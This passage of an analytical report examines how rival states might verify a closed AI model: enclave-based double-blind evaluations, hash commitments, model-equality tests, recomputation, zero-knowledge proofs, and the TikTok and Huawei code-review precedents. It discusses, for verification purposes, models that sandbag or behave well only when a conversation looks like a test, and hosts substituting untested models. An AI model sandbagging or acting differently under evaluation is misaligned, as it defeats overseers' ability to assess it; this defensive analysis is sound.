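Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. They cite the same OpenMined report, which contains no measurement close to two hours. Their figure doesn't conflict with the 28 minutes, but it is probably a loose upper limit on the whole session rather than an estimate of the running time, which was at most 71 seconds.

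If E's researchers needed 40 programs to follow up a strange result, approval at even 27 minutes each would take about 18 hours of meetings, which E could tolerate. But the reviewers in 2024 had no secrets to protect, and H's reviewers would read each program much more slowly. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also meant to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the trial, but they give no figure for that delay, which could easily exceed the 28 minutes.

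The trial exposed some things that H and E would want to hide. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Beers and Toner add that Anthropic had access to the code UK AISI used to query the model. They still concluded that the foundational research challenges had been addressed and that engineering work remained. This was premature, because nobody had yet used the method on anything its owner wanted to keep secret. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks as an early supporter of PySyft.

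### Google's closed model

Google announced the second pilot on 27 August 2026. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are private. This was a modest choice for a model Google calls "frontier class". *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, and the public had been using it for over a year. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (Google, 2026) shows that a successor was already in preview by March. Google was therefore risking real trade secrets, but not its most valuable ones.

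The first examiner, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The second was the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which says it consists of a research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, working with the government agency IMDA. It used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

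AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons has good reason to hold some prompts back. Its official AILuminate test has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, but MLCommons tests many closed models through their makers' APIs, which reveals the prompts to those companies.

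The test ran on one rented machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor using TDX and a single 80-gigabyte H100. It broadly followed the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose. Google published a mock interface to the model, the examiner wrote prompts and code to fit it, and Google's serving software ran the model inside the enclave.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither examiner could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI held the keys to its prompts and the model's outputs, and its staff graded the outputs themselves. This would suit E, whose biologists could judge a laboratory protocol directly instead of writing their criteria into a program for H to approve. It also meant that full answers left the enclave. That posed little risk to Google, since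 anyone can buy answers from Flash-Lite, but H would be releasing a helpful-only model's answers about dangerous biology.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, private weights |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore AISI |
| Examiner | UK AISI | AVERI, then Singapore AISI |
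| Chips | H100 and AMD processor | H100 and Intel processor |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Attestation checked by | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Host's code | Fully visible | Partly hidden and unchecked |

The joint paper by Trask and colleagues gives no scores. It also omits the number of prompts, so readers cannot work out how strong a run of safe answers would be as evidence of safety. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) refers readers to the paper for "methodology and findings", but the paper's findings are about the procedure. Singapore belongs to an international network of government institutes that has published advice on what evaluators should disclose. One post in that series, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators provide enough information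 for others to understand and trust their results. Leaving out the scores is defensible in a trial of the procedure, but the public learns nothing from the pilot about how safe Flash-Lite is.

Scores would also have helped check the enclave setup. AVERI could have sent a batch of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and the ordinary API and compared the answers. The paper reports no such comparison.

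### How much the examiners had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues propose a procedure in which the examiner doesn't need to trust the host, because the examiner can rebuild the enclave's software, read most of the host's code and confirm that the hidden lines cannot send anything out. The paper discloses several ways in which the pilot fell short of this procedure.

Google's engineers could not run Flash-Lite using only operations from open-source libraries. Replacing the proprietary ones would have taken too much work, so some of the code that handled the examiners' prompts had not been read by anyone outside Google or checked against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The gap is important because the unchecked code could have included a line that copied prompts to a hidden file.

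The operating system had a different problem. Google publishes the system's source code and the measurements it should produce, but each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without the keys can rebuild the system and get the same measurement. An examiner who wanted to know whether the published source was what ran had to rely on outsiders who had validated the build process.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The examiners therefore had to rely on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine, even though the enclave was supposed to block Google's access. In 2024, Microsoft and NVIDIA handled attestation, and neither was a party to the test.

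Google also owned the building. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. That claim is too strong after the TEE.fail attack on the memory of current servers.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. It would have had to deceive partners whose approval it wanted, for the sake of a few prompts about an ageing model. AVERI's main concern was that prompts would end up in later training data by accident. The pilot protected well against this, because Google's logs would not have held readable prompts and a careless engineer could not have copied them into a dataset. E is worried about a host that would cheat on purpose, and the pilot offered much less protection against such a host.

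H could fix some of these faults by using a third party's cloud and an attestation service that E runs itself. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say anyone can run such a service. Rewriting the model's code would be harder. Google judged that job too large for a small model in a friendly pilot, and H would have to do it for a model with a trillion weights.

### What neither pilot tried

In both pilots, the examiners had only black-box access. Neither pilot included any of the deeper tests that Tlaie and Farrell list, such as fine-tuning and gradient analysis.

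The largest omission for E is fine-tuning, since nobody has shown that a host will allow it on a closed model inside an enclave. Google's software in the pilot was built to serve answers. To support training, Google would probably have had to add other code, which it might guard even more closely, and reviewers would have had to approve a program that changes the weights.

The pilots also left out agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. AVERI's prompts were very different from such tasks. AILuminate handled only single prompts and single replies at its launch in December 2024, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Agents are awkward to test in an enclave because its operators cut outside connections to protect the secrets, so the agent's tools would have to run inside.

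Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could nevertheless make hacking tests safer. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or the software containing it, the enclave's measurement would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the attestation they describe measures each layer of software only as it loads, so the measurement would not change if a model altered a program that was already running. To detect that, the enclave would need a monitor that kept measuring during the test.

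Flash-Lite was also small enough to run on one H100, so its weights presumably took up less than 80 gigabytes. H's terabyte would need at least 13 of those chips for the weights alone, and a single machine usually holds eight. The 2024 report warned of a new kind of leak in clusters of machines, where the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of the model. The paper's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not a measurement in the pilot, and it doesn't settle how a cluster would perform.

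According to both reports, the people involved think the main obstacles are now legal agreements, code review and coordination between organisations, rather than computing speed. Participants in 2024 asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Such an icon would help a company that wants a routine test, but E would still want to see the certificates.

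### Plans for deeper access

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, would bring white-box work into the enclave. It describes a standard interface between the examiner's tools and the model. The examiner would request signals computed from the model's internals but would never receive the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. The design targets problems that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities and dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed.

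E could run its probes for deception through such an interface. If the interface were standard, H could review it once instead of reading a new program for every experiment. E would need to review it just as carefully, because every probe would be worthless if the interface returned false activations.

So far this is only a design. The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but says that someone still has to build and test the interface. It proposes a small pilot facility and gives three ways of dividing control over the machines, so that a host could choose one it found acceptable. The paper's confidence in the hardware seems justified for companies that trust the data centre's owner, but it is doubtful for H and E because physical attacks still work.

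According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers across the field now largely agree that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but the infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

The US government has begun to work on that gap. In March 2026 its AI testing body, CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement reports no evaluations yet. It gives workforce and productivity effects as examples of what to measure, so the first studies may have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

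NIST also uses a more traditional way to keep a test secret. In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, it tests volunteers' models on unseen data in its own closed environment. The questions stay secret because the examiner controls the machines, but H would refuse to give E that control.

### What Singapore could conclude

Singapore's part of the pilot is the closest precedent for E's visit, because a foreign government's institute tested an American company's closed model without revealing its prompts. However, Singapore and the United States were on good terms, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists both as members of the same network of institutes.

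The pilot could give Singapore some evidence on the safeguard claim. If Flash-Lite refused the harmful requests, and the enclave worked, the refusals could not be the result of Google preparing it for those exact prompts. If it complied, Singapore had found a weakness. But Singapore tested a model on one machine, and the paper does not mention the filters and account monitoring that surround Google's released products. Testing through an ordinary paid account would have covered more of the real system, but it would have shown Google the prompts. With the enclave, Singapore could keep the prompts private and use them again on the next Gemini model.

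Good answers to such prompts are limited evidence. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the AILuminate user as naive or moderately knowledgeable, which leaves out skilled attackers. In a separate benchmark, MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks, and all of them did worse than on plain prompts. MLCommons also warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. Singapore's own prompts may have been more aggressive, but the paper gives no examples.

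Singapore could have learned about the model's capabilities only from a harmful answer, which would show that the model was able to give it. The paper mentions no helpful-only version, so a refusal would not show whether Flash-Lite had the knowledge. The pilot offered no real evidence against hidden behaviour, because Singapore had no access to the model's internals. Keeping the prompts secret stops a host from training a model to pass or fail those particular prompts, but the model could still behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test.

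Singapore also had to assume that it was testing Flash-Lite. Attestation covered the software in the enclave, but Google streamed the weights in during initialisation. The paper describes no step that compared those weights with the ones Google serves to customers. If Google had loaded a more cautious model, the attestation could have looked the same.

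## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

Singapore's examiners had no proof that the weights in the enclave were the ones behind Google's public service. E needs proof of three things. The weights E tested must be the ones H's servers load for customers. The surrounding system, meaning the standing instructions, filters and tools, must also match. Both must stay the same after E's examiners leave.

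H could mislead E without falsifying anything. Suppose H trains model A without virology papers and model B with them. H brings A to the test, lets E fine-tune it and inspect its internals, and reports every score truthfully. E correctly concludes that A cannot answer the 300 questions. H then sells access to B, so E's report is true but describes a model that nobody uses.

The problem is smallest for the safeguard claim, which E can test on the released system. The capability claim is harder, because comparing files cannot match a helpful-only version to the released one. E could instead ask for the released weights and train away the refusals itself. E's result would then apply to a file that it can later look for on H's servers.

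### The Chatbot Arena case

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies often advertise. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on the site, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. Outsiders could run the released version and compare because Llama 4 has open weights, but nobody outside H could do that with H's closed model.

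The site's rules allowed such a mismatch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Companies could also test many variants and publish only the best score. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main site before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate vision ranking.

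To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That difference was due to chance, so a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The team's simulations also show a gain, but the paper gives its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this conflict.

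In a test for dangerous capabilities, a dishonest host would try several variants of the model and keep the one with the lowest score. The examiner should therefore require the host to name one version before the first question, and should report any test the host withdraws from.

### Committing to a file with a hash

H can identify a version by giving E a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a fingerprint that E might take away from a visit. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so H cannot later pass off another file as the one it committed to.

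A computer that reads and hashes two gigabytes per second would need only a little over eight minutes for H's terabyte of weights. The hash doesn't help anyone reconstruct the weights, though someone with a stolen copy could use it to confirm that the copy was genuine.

A hash of the weights file does not show that any machine is running that file, and when working on site, E would have to trust H's computer to calculate the hash. An enclave offers better evidence if the attested software hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the result in the signed report.

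A hash check is also stricter than E needs. A host may store the weights at lower precision for its customers, or rearrange them to spread them across more chips. Either change gives a new hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. British reviewers of Huawei's equipment had similar difficulty matching the source code they read to the software in use. E should ask for the hash of the exact file that H will deploy, or have an enclave perform the conversion and sign the hashes of both files.

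### Attesting the deployed copy

If H also ran its public service in enclaves, each server could sign a report containing the hash of its weights, and E would compare that hash with the one from the test. The report could also cover the filters and standing instructions, which makes attestation the most complete method available.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much an enclave slows an eight-billion-weight Llama model on one H100. The enclave reduced tokens per second by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. A busy commercial service would be closer to 3%. Moving all of H's servers to suitable hardware and opening enough of their software for outsiders to make sense of the enclave's measurements would be a larger burden than the slowdown.

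H could still run one attested server for E and thousands of unattested ones for everybody else. To prevent this, customers' software would have to refuse any server without a valid report. An unattested server would then fail for every customer, including those E secretly controls. Even then, because H owns all the machines, it could use the memory attacks described earlier to forge reports.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips built to resist that kind of tampering. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does, and would erase its signing key if anyone broke in. Such chips could block a model from running without agreed safeguards. This would suit H and E well, but the design still needs years of development, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise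 on security.

### Comparing answers from two endpoints

E can also compare the answers of the tested model with those of the public service, which requires no special hardware. Language models choose their words partly at random, so E has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Let S(P, Q) be the average similarity between an answer from model P and an answer from model Q to the same prompt, counted as the number of positions where both have the same token. The distance between the models is

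D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

If P and Q are the same model, answers from different samples are about as similar as answers from the same sample, so D is close to zero. To check whether a larger D could be due to chance, the examiner shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart as the real ones.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each, and at most 50 tokens per answer. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it distinguished a small Llama 3.1 model from a large one only 75% of the time. The team also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.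 The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed.

The test is much weaker against a host that cheats only some of the time. If H answers a fraction f of requests with another model, the distance falls from D to f² × D. At f = 0.2, only 4% of the distance remains, and E would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it as reliably. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy. They also point out that a host can recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

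E could take 250 short answers, only about 50 kilobytes of text, from the test as its reference sample. In a remote or on-site test, H would see the prompts and could watch for them later. An enclave that releases the answers only to E would keep the prompts secret until E sent them to the public service, after which E would need new prompts.

Newer tests mostly target companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a swapped model 78% of the time and a slight change in randomness only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was just set to reason for longer or shorter. An alarm would therefore justify questions to H but would not prove a swap. A pass proves even less. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to resellers, warns that a pass covers only the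 answers sampled and does not certify the service.

E can use similar methods to check whether the model stays the same over time, by comparing the service's current answers with its past ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the weights may change which one the model outputs. Regular monitoring is cheap for a government. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that one project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An alarm would show only that something has changed, and E would then have to decide whether to test again.

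### Recomputing sampled answers

A much more sensitive check is to run the tested model again on the same conversation. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score. Many systems then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest value of score(i) + T × g(i)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and g(i) is a random number generated from a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get almost the same choices, but small rounding differences between chips prevent a perfect match.

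Comparing whole answers is unreliable because one early difference can change the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead feeds the provider's complete answer into the trusted copy and checks each token against what the copy would produce from the preceding text. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The check detected compression of the weights to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Checking is faster than writing the answer because the computer can process all the tokens at once.

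These experiments changed the precision, settings and random seeds of models, and introduced some bugs. They did not include a model fine-tuned to behave differently on one subject. If H's deployed model differed from the tested one only in its answers about viruses, the two could match on thousands of ordinary conversations. To catch the difference, E's sample would have to include conversations about biology.

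E cannot recompute the answers without the weights, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot use the method on a closed model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the trusted copy on a separate, isolated server belonging to the provider, to catch thieves who hide pieces of the weights in a model's answers. H and E could adapt this arrangement by using an enclave to hold the tested weights, receive sampled conversations and release only the percentage of matching tokens.

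### Proving a result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof would let E check the computation without an enclave or a copy of the weights. H first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. It then runs the model and converts the arithmetic into a large set of equations. It uses these to produce a proof that the committed weights give this answer to this prompt. E's computer checks the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

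*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combined many such proofs to show that a secret model had earned a particular score. The largest models it demonstrated this on were medium-sized transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It also proposed that a company answer customers immediately and produce a proof only when someone challenges an answer.

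Proving has since become much faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which, according to Solberg, handles about 111 tokens per second on a much larger model.

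| System | Model | Speed of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 to commit to the weights | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a stretch of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. If each of 300 such questions took up one stretch, the proofs would take about 46 minutes on one H100, and probably longer for H's larger model. That is practical for a test, but proving every answer to every customer would take far too much compute. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the ordinary compute. Proving one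 randomly chosen answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to 10%.

Sable is unsuitable for H as it stands. Solberg calculates that its proofs would give away a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

Both newer systems also change the model slightly, because the proofs require whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranks the same next token first as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's differs from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. If H proved its test results with the whole-number version but served customers the original, E would again have tested a model that was not in use. To prevent this, H would have to deploy the whole-number version. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the mismatch by proving answers from unmodified commercial software, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450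 seconds.

None of these proofs hides the questions from H, whose computers have to process them to run the model, so E would still need an enclave for its virology questions. A proof would also be valid if the committed model sandbagged, so it cannot rule out a misleading score.

### What a hash and a sample would tell state E

Suppose E tested a model in an enclave and kept the hash of its weights. Six months later, E has 60 conversations from H's public service, each with 500 tokens of answers. E cannot check them against the hash directly, because text does not reveal which weights produced it. So H loads the tested weights into a recomputation enclave, which confirms that their hash matches E's. H also supplies the random seeds and, in encrypted form, the service's standing instructions.

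If about 98% of tokens match when the host is honest, E should expect around 10 mismatches per conversation. A slightly altered model that matched 95% of the time would produce about 25, and an unrelated model many more. If all 60 conversations fall in the range expected from an honest host, E can conclude that they came from the tested weights, or from a model that behaves almost identically on those subjects. E has also confirmed the standing instructions, since different ones would have changed the scores. But it has learned little about the filters, which may block an answer without changing how the model writes the others.

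How far this result applies to the rest of the service depends on who chose the conversations. If H chose them, it could have picked 60 that came from the tested model. If E drew them at random from all the service's traffic, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share from other models. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 conversations. H could make a random draw possible by using a hash to commit to each day's traffic log before E names the entries to check. The enclave could check those entries without showing customers' conversations to E.

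If H also runs model B on separate machines for its army or for a few chosen companies, B's conversations never enter the log. All 60 samples would still pass, as would 60,000, because E draws them from a pool that contains none of B's answers. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. They can show that a particular answer came from the tested model, but not that H has no other model.

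To rule out a second model, E would have to account for H's computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes re-running random samples of the work a state declares and tracking the state's computing capacity so that little is left for undeclared work. A power meter might help reveal such work. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the operator controls the machines' clocks, number formats and idle states, which all affect how much computing a given amount of power represents. The meter also cannot confirm that the declared work took place. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres, but it is a working draft that asks experts to find its mistakes.

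A single server can run a model with a trillion weights, so E would have to account for H's chips to within about one server to rule out a second model of that size. Without such an inventory, E can at best verify the service that H sells to the public. If E mainly fears what H's own government might do with a dangerous model, that service may be the wrong one to check.

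## Two cases of supervised code review: TikTok and Huawei

No rival states have yet arranged an inspection of an AI model like E's, but the United States and Britain have each had to decide whether to trust software from a Chinese company. TikTok and Huawei both accepted supervised review of their source code. Britain's reviewers struggled to show that the Huawei code they read was the code in use. The American case also involved the trained models that choose which videos TikTok users see.

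### What Project Texas promised

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a company based in China, and had about 170 million monthly users in the United States. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to gather data on Americans or secretly influence what they saw. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a plan to separate its American operations from ByteDance and have the American software company Oracle check the code. The name refers to Oracle's headquarters in Texas, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022).

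A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would control American users' data and decisions about content. Its board would report to CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, rather than to ByteDance, according to Lawfare. TikTok says it has spent more than $2 billion to protect American users' data, Fortune (2024) reports.

TikTok sent the government a draft agreement in August 2022. Sworn statements in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II* (2024) describe how code would reach American users under it:

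1. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, write an update and send it to a Dedicated Transparency Center that Oracle operates.
2. Oracle and USDS inspect the update. Nothing runs in the United States until they have finished.
3. They build the inspected code into a working program and run the server side, including the engine that recommends videos, in Oracle's cloud.
4. Another firm, the Source Code Inspector, checks that Oracle and USDS did this properly.

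TikTok told Maryland legislators in 2024 that Oracle would also compile the phone app (turn its source code into a program a phone can run) and deliver it to the app stores. This was the plan's best feature, because if Oracle compiles the code it has inspected, ByteDance cannot show the inspectors one version and ship another.

The two sides never signed the agreement, but TikTok carried out parts of it voluntarily. Oracle began reviewing code in August 2022, and the first Dedicated Transparency Center opened in Maryland in January 2023, according to TikTok's own timeline. Progress was slow, and in May 2023 BNN Bloomberg reported that Oracle had started inspecting portions of the code and would get full access "soon".

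The Dedicated Transparency Center gave Oracle's reviewers the source code. Journalists who toured a TikTok transparency center got a briefing on Project Texas, but Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center* explains that the terms of the visit barred them from quoting it. The briefing is therefore weak evidence for anyone who did not attend.

### Why the US government refused

In March 2023, the government told ByteDance that the draft agreement was not enough and that it wanted a sale. When TikTok later challenged the law requiring a sale, David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained the government's reasons in a July 2024 sworn statement.

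One objection was the amount of code. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code had two billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years even if ByteDance stopped changing it, and ByteDance had no plans to stop. Newman concluded that perfect review was impossible.

TikTok's witnesses replied that nobody reviews code line by line. Christopher Simkins, a consultant who had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, pointed out that the two billion lines covered the whole platform and the iPhone app had only 18.6 million. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for the initial review. Simkins considered this realistic because reviewers scan most code automatically, compare borrowed code with the public original, and read only selected parts by hand. After the initial review, they mainly need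 to check what has changed. Steven Weber, another of TikTok's witnesses, added that the government didn't require perfect review from any other technology company.

Both timetables depend on software doing most of the review. Finishing in three years would require reviewing about 1.8 million lines a day, and finishing in 180 days would require 11 million. One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need more than 5,000 years to read the code.

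TikTok's argument is convincing for ordinary security flaws, which reviewers throughout the industry look for this way. It is weaker against a developer who hides something, because they can put it where reviewers look last. The comparison with the iPhone app does not help much either, because the app makes up less than 1% of the code and the recommendation engine runs on Oracle's servers.

Newman's stronger objection was that even a complete review would miss some kinds of manipulation. TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, which the company calls "heating". The code for this is legitimate, and it works the same way whether an employee promotes a video to please advertisers or the Chinese government. Simkins answered that USDS would have to approve each promotion and that Oracle could audit the records. The records would show who promoted each video but probably not the reason.

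Newman also argued that the government can monitor an agreement only if it has some basic trust in the company, because the company makes the daily decisions. Weber replied that outside monitoring exists to make up for a lack of trust, and that the government had accepted it even for Chinese companies guilty of crimes. Weber's point holds only when a monitor can recognise a violation, such as a missing log or an unreviewed update. A monitor might not be able to tell improper heating from normal business.

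The draft agreement let the government shut the app down temporarily, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch". It applied only to listed violations, such as running unreviewed code. Suspicion about the algorithm was not on the list, so the government could not have used the switch in the case it feared most. William Farrell, USDS's security officer, said that officials had never raised this problem during the negotiations and that TikTok would have discussed changes.

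No court decided who was right about code review. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a judgement on which it should defer to the government. The Supreme Court then ruled on 17 January 2025, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland, Att'y Gen*, and the law stood.

### What the change of owners did

In January 2026, ByteDance moved TikTok's American operations into a joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20%, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, according to Fortune (2026).

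Oracle's role as a reviewer seems to have shrunk. Under the 2022 draft, Oracle was to inspect the code and report to the government. According to the joint venture's announcement, carried by Silver Lake, the venture itself reviews the code, "assisted by" Oracle. Oracle also now owns part of the business it helps check, so it would lose money if a review led to a shutdown.

The joint venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and has promised to retrain it on American users' data. Quartz (2026) reports that the venture retrains and reviews the algorithm only after ByteDance hands it over. The think tank FDD (2026), which had supported the government in court, objects that TikTok already retrained its software this way and that ByteDance still controls the source code. The 2022 draft had also put training in Oracle's cloud, under the control of USDS, so the new arrangement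 for the algorithm resembles the one the government had rejected.

US senator Markey (2026) asked the joint venture in May whether it would retrain the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, and whether it had finished reviewing ByteDance's original code. He also warned that if ByteDance sent an urgent security fix with something malicious hidden inside, the joint venture would have to either release it unreviewed or leave users exposed while reviewing it. Any reviewer of updates could face this problem. In a second letter, to Oracle, Markey complained that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing.

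### What a recommender's source code leaves out

TikTok's engine picks a pool of candidate videos for each user, and trained models then score and rank them. The source code contains the procedure for computing a score, but the numbers that procedure uses come from training and are stored in separate files.

A toy recommender with two weights shows why this matters. Let a be the share of a video that the user will probably watch, and let b be 1 if the video is about a certain protest and 0 if it isn't. The code computes

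score = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

A cooking video has a = 0.6 and b = 0, and a protest video has a = 0.8 and b = 1. If the weights on a and b are 1 and 0, the protest video scores 0.8 and ranks above the cooking video, which scores 0.6. If the weights are 1 and −0.3, the protest video scores 0.5 and ranks below the cooking video, which still scores 0.6. The formula in the code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer could read every line of the code without seeing the difference.

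In this toy example, the reviewer could open the file of weights and notice the −0.3. A real model has far more weights, and none is labelled "protest". The model may have learned to recognise the topic from many other signals combined. It may also rank protest videos low for an innocent reason, such as users skipping them.

Simkins wanted the review to stop outsiders from secretly tampering with the engine once it was running. He acknowledged that its purpose was not necessarily to find out how the algorithm makes its decisions. Preventing tampering is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open whether the trained model already favours some content.

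To find that out, an examiner would need to run the trained model. The examiner could create pairs of artificial videos that differ only in topic, show them to simulated users and compare the model's scores. The examiner would also need the training data, the measure that training optimises, the records of manual promotion, and evidence that the tested model is the one serving users.

Retraining removes any preference stored in ByteDance's old weights if the joint venture starts from random weights and uses data it has chosen. If it continues training from the old weights instead, some of that preference could survive, just as hidden behaviours in language models can survive further training. In both cases, code licensed from ByteDance may still define what the model learns to maximise.

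### The Huawei centre at Banbury

Huawei makes equipment for telephone and internet networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, supervised the technical work. Its chief executive chaired an oversight board, set up in 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the evaluation centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The evaluation centre clearly acted independently in 2019, when, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), it delayed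 giving Huawei the full details of a serious flaw so that Britain could protect its networks first.

The board's early verdicts were favourable. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated".

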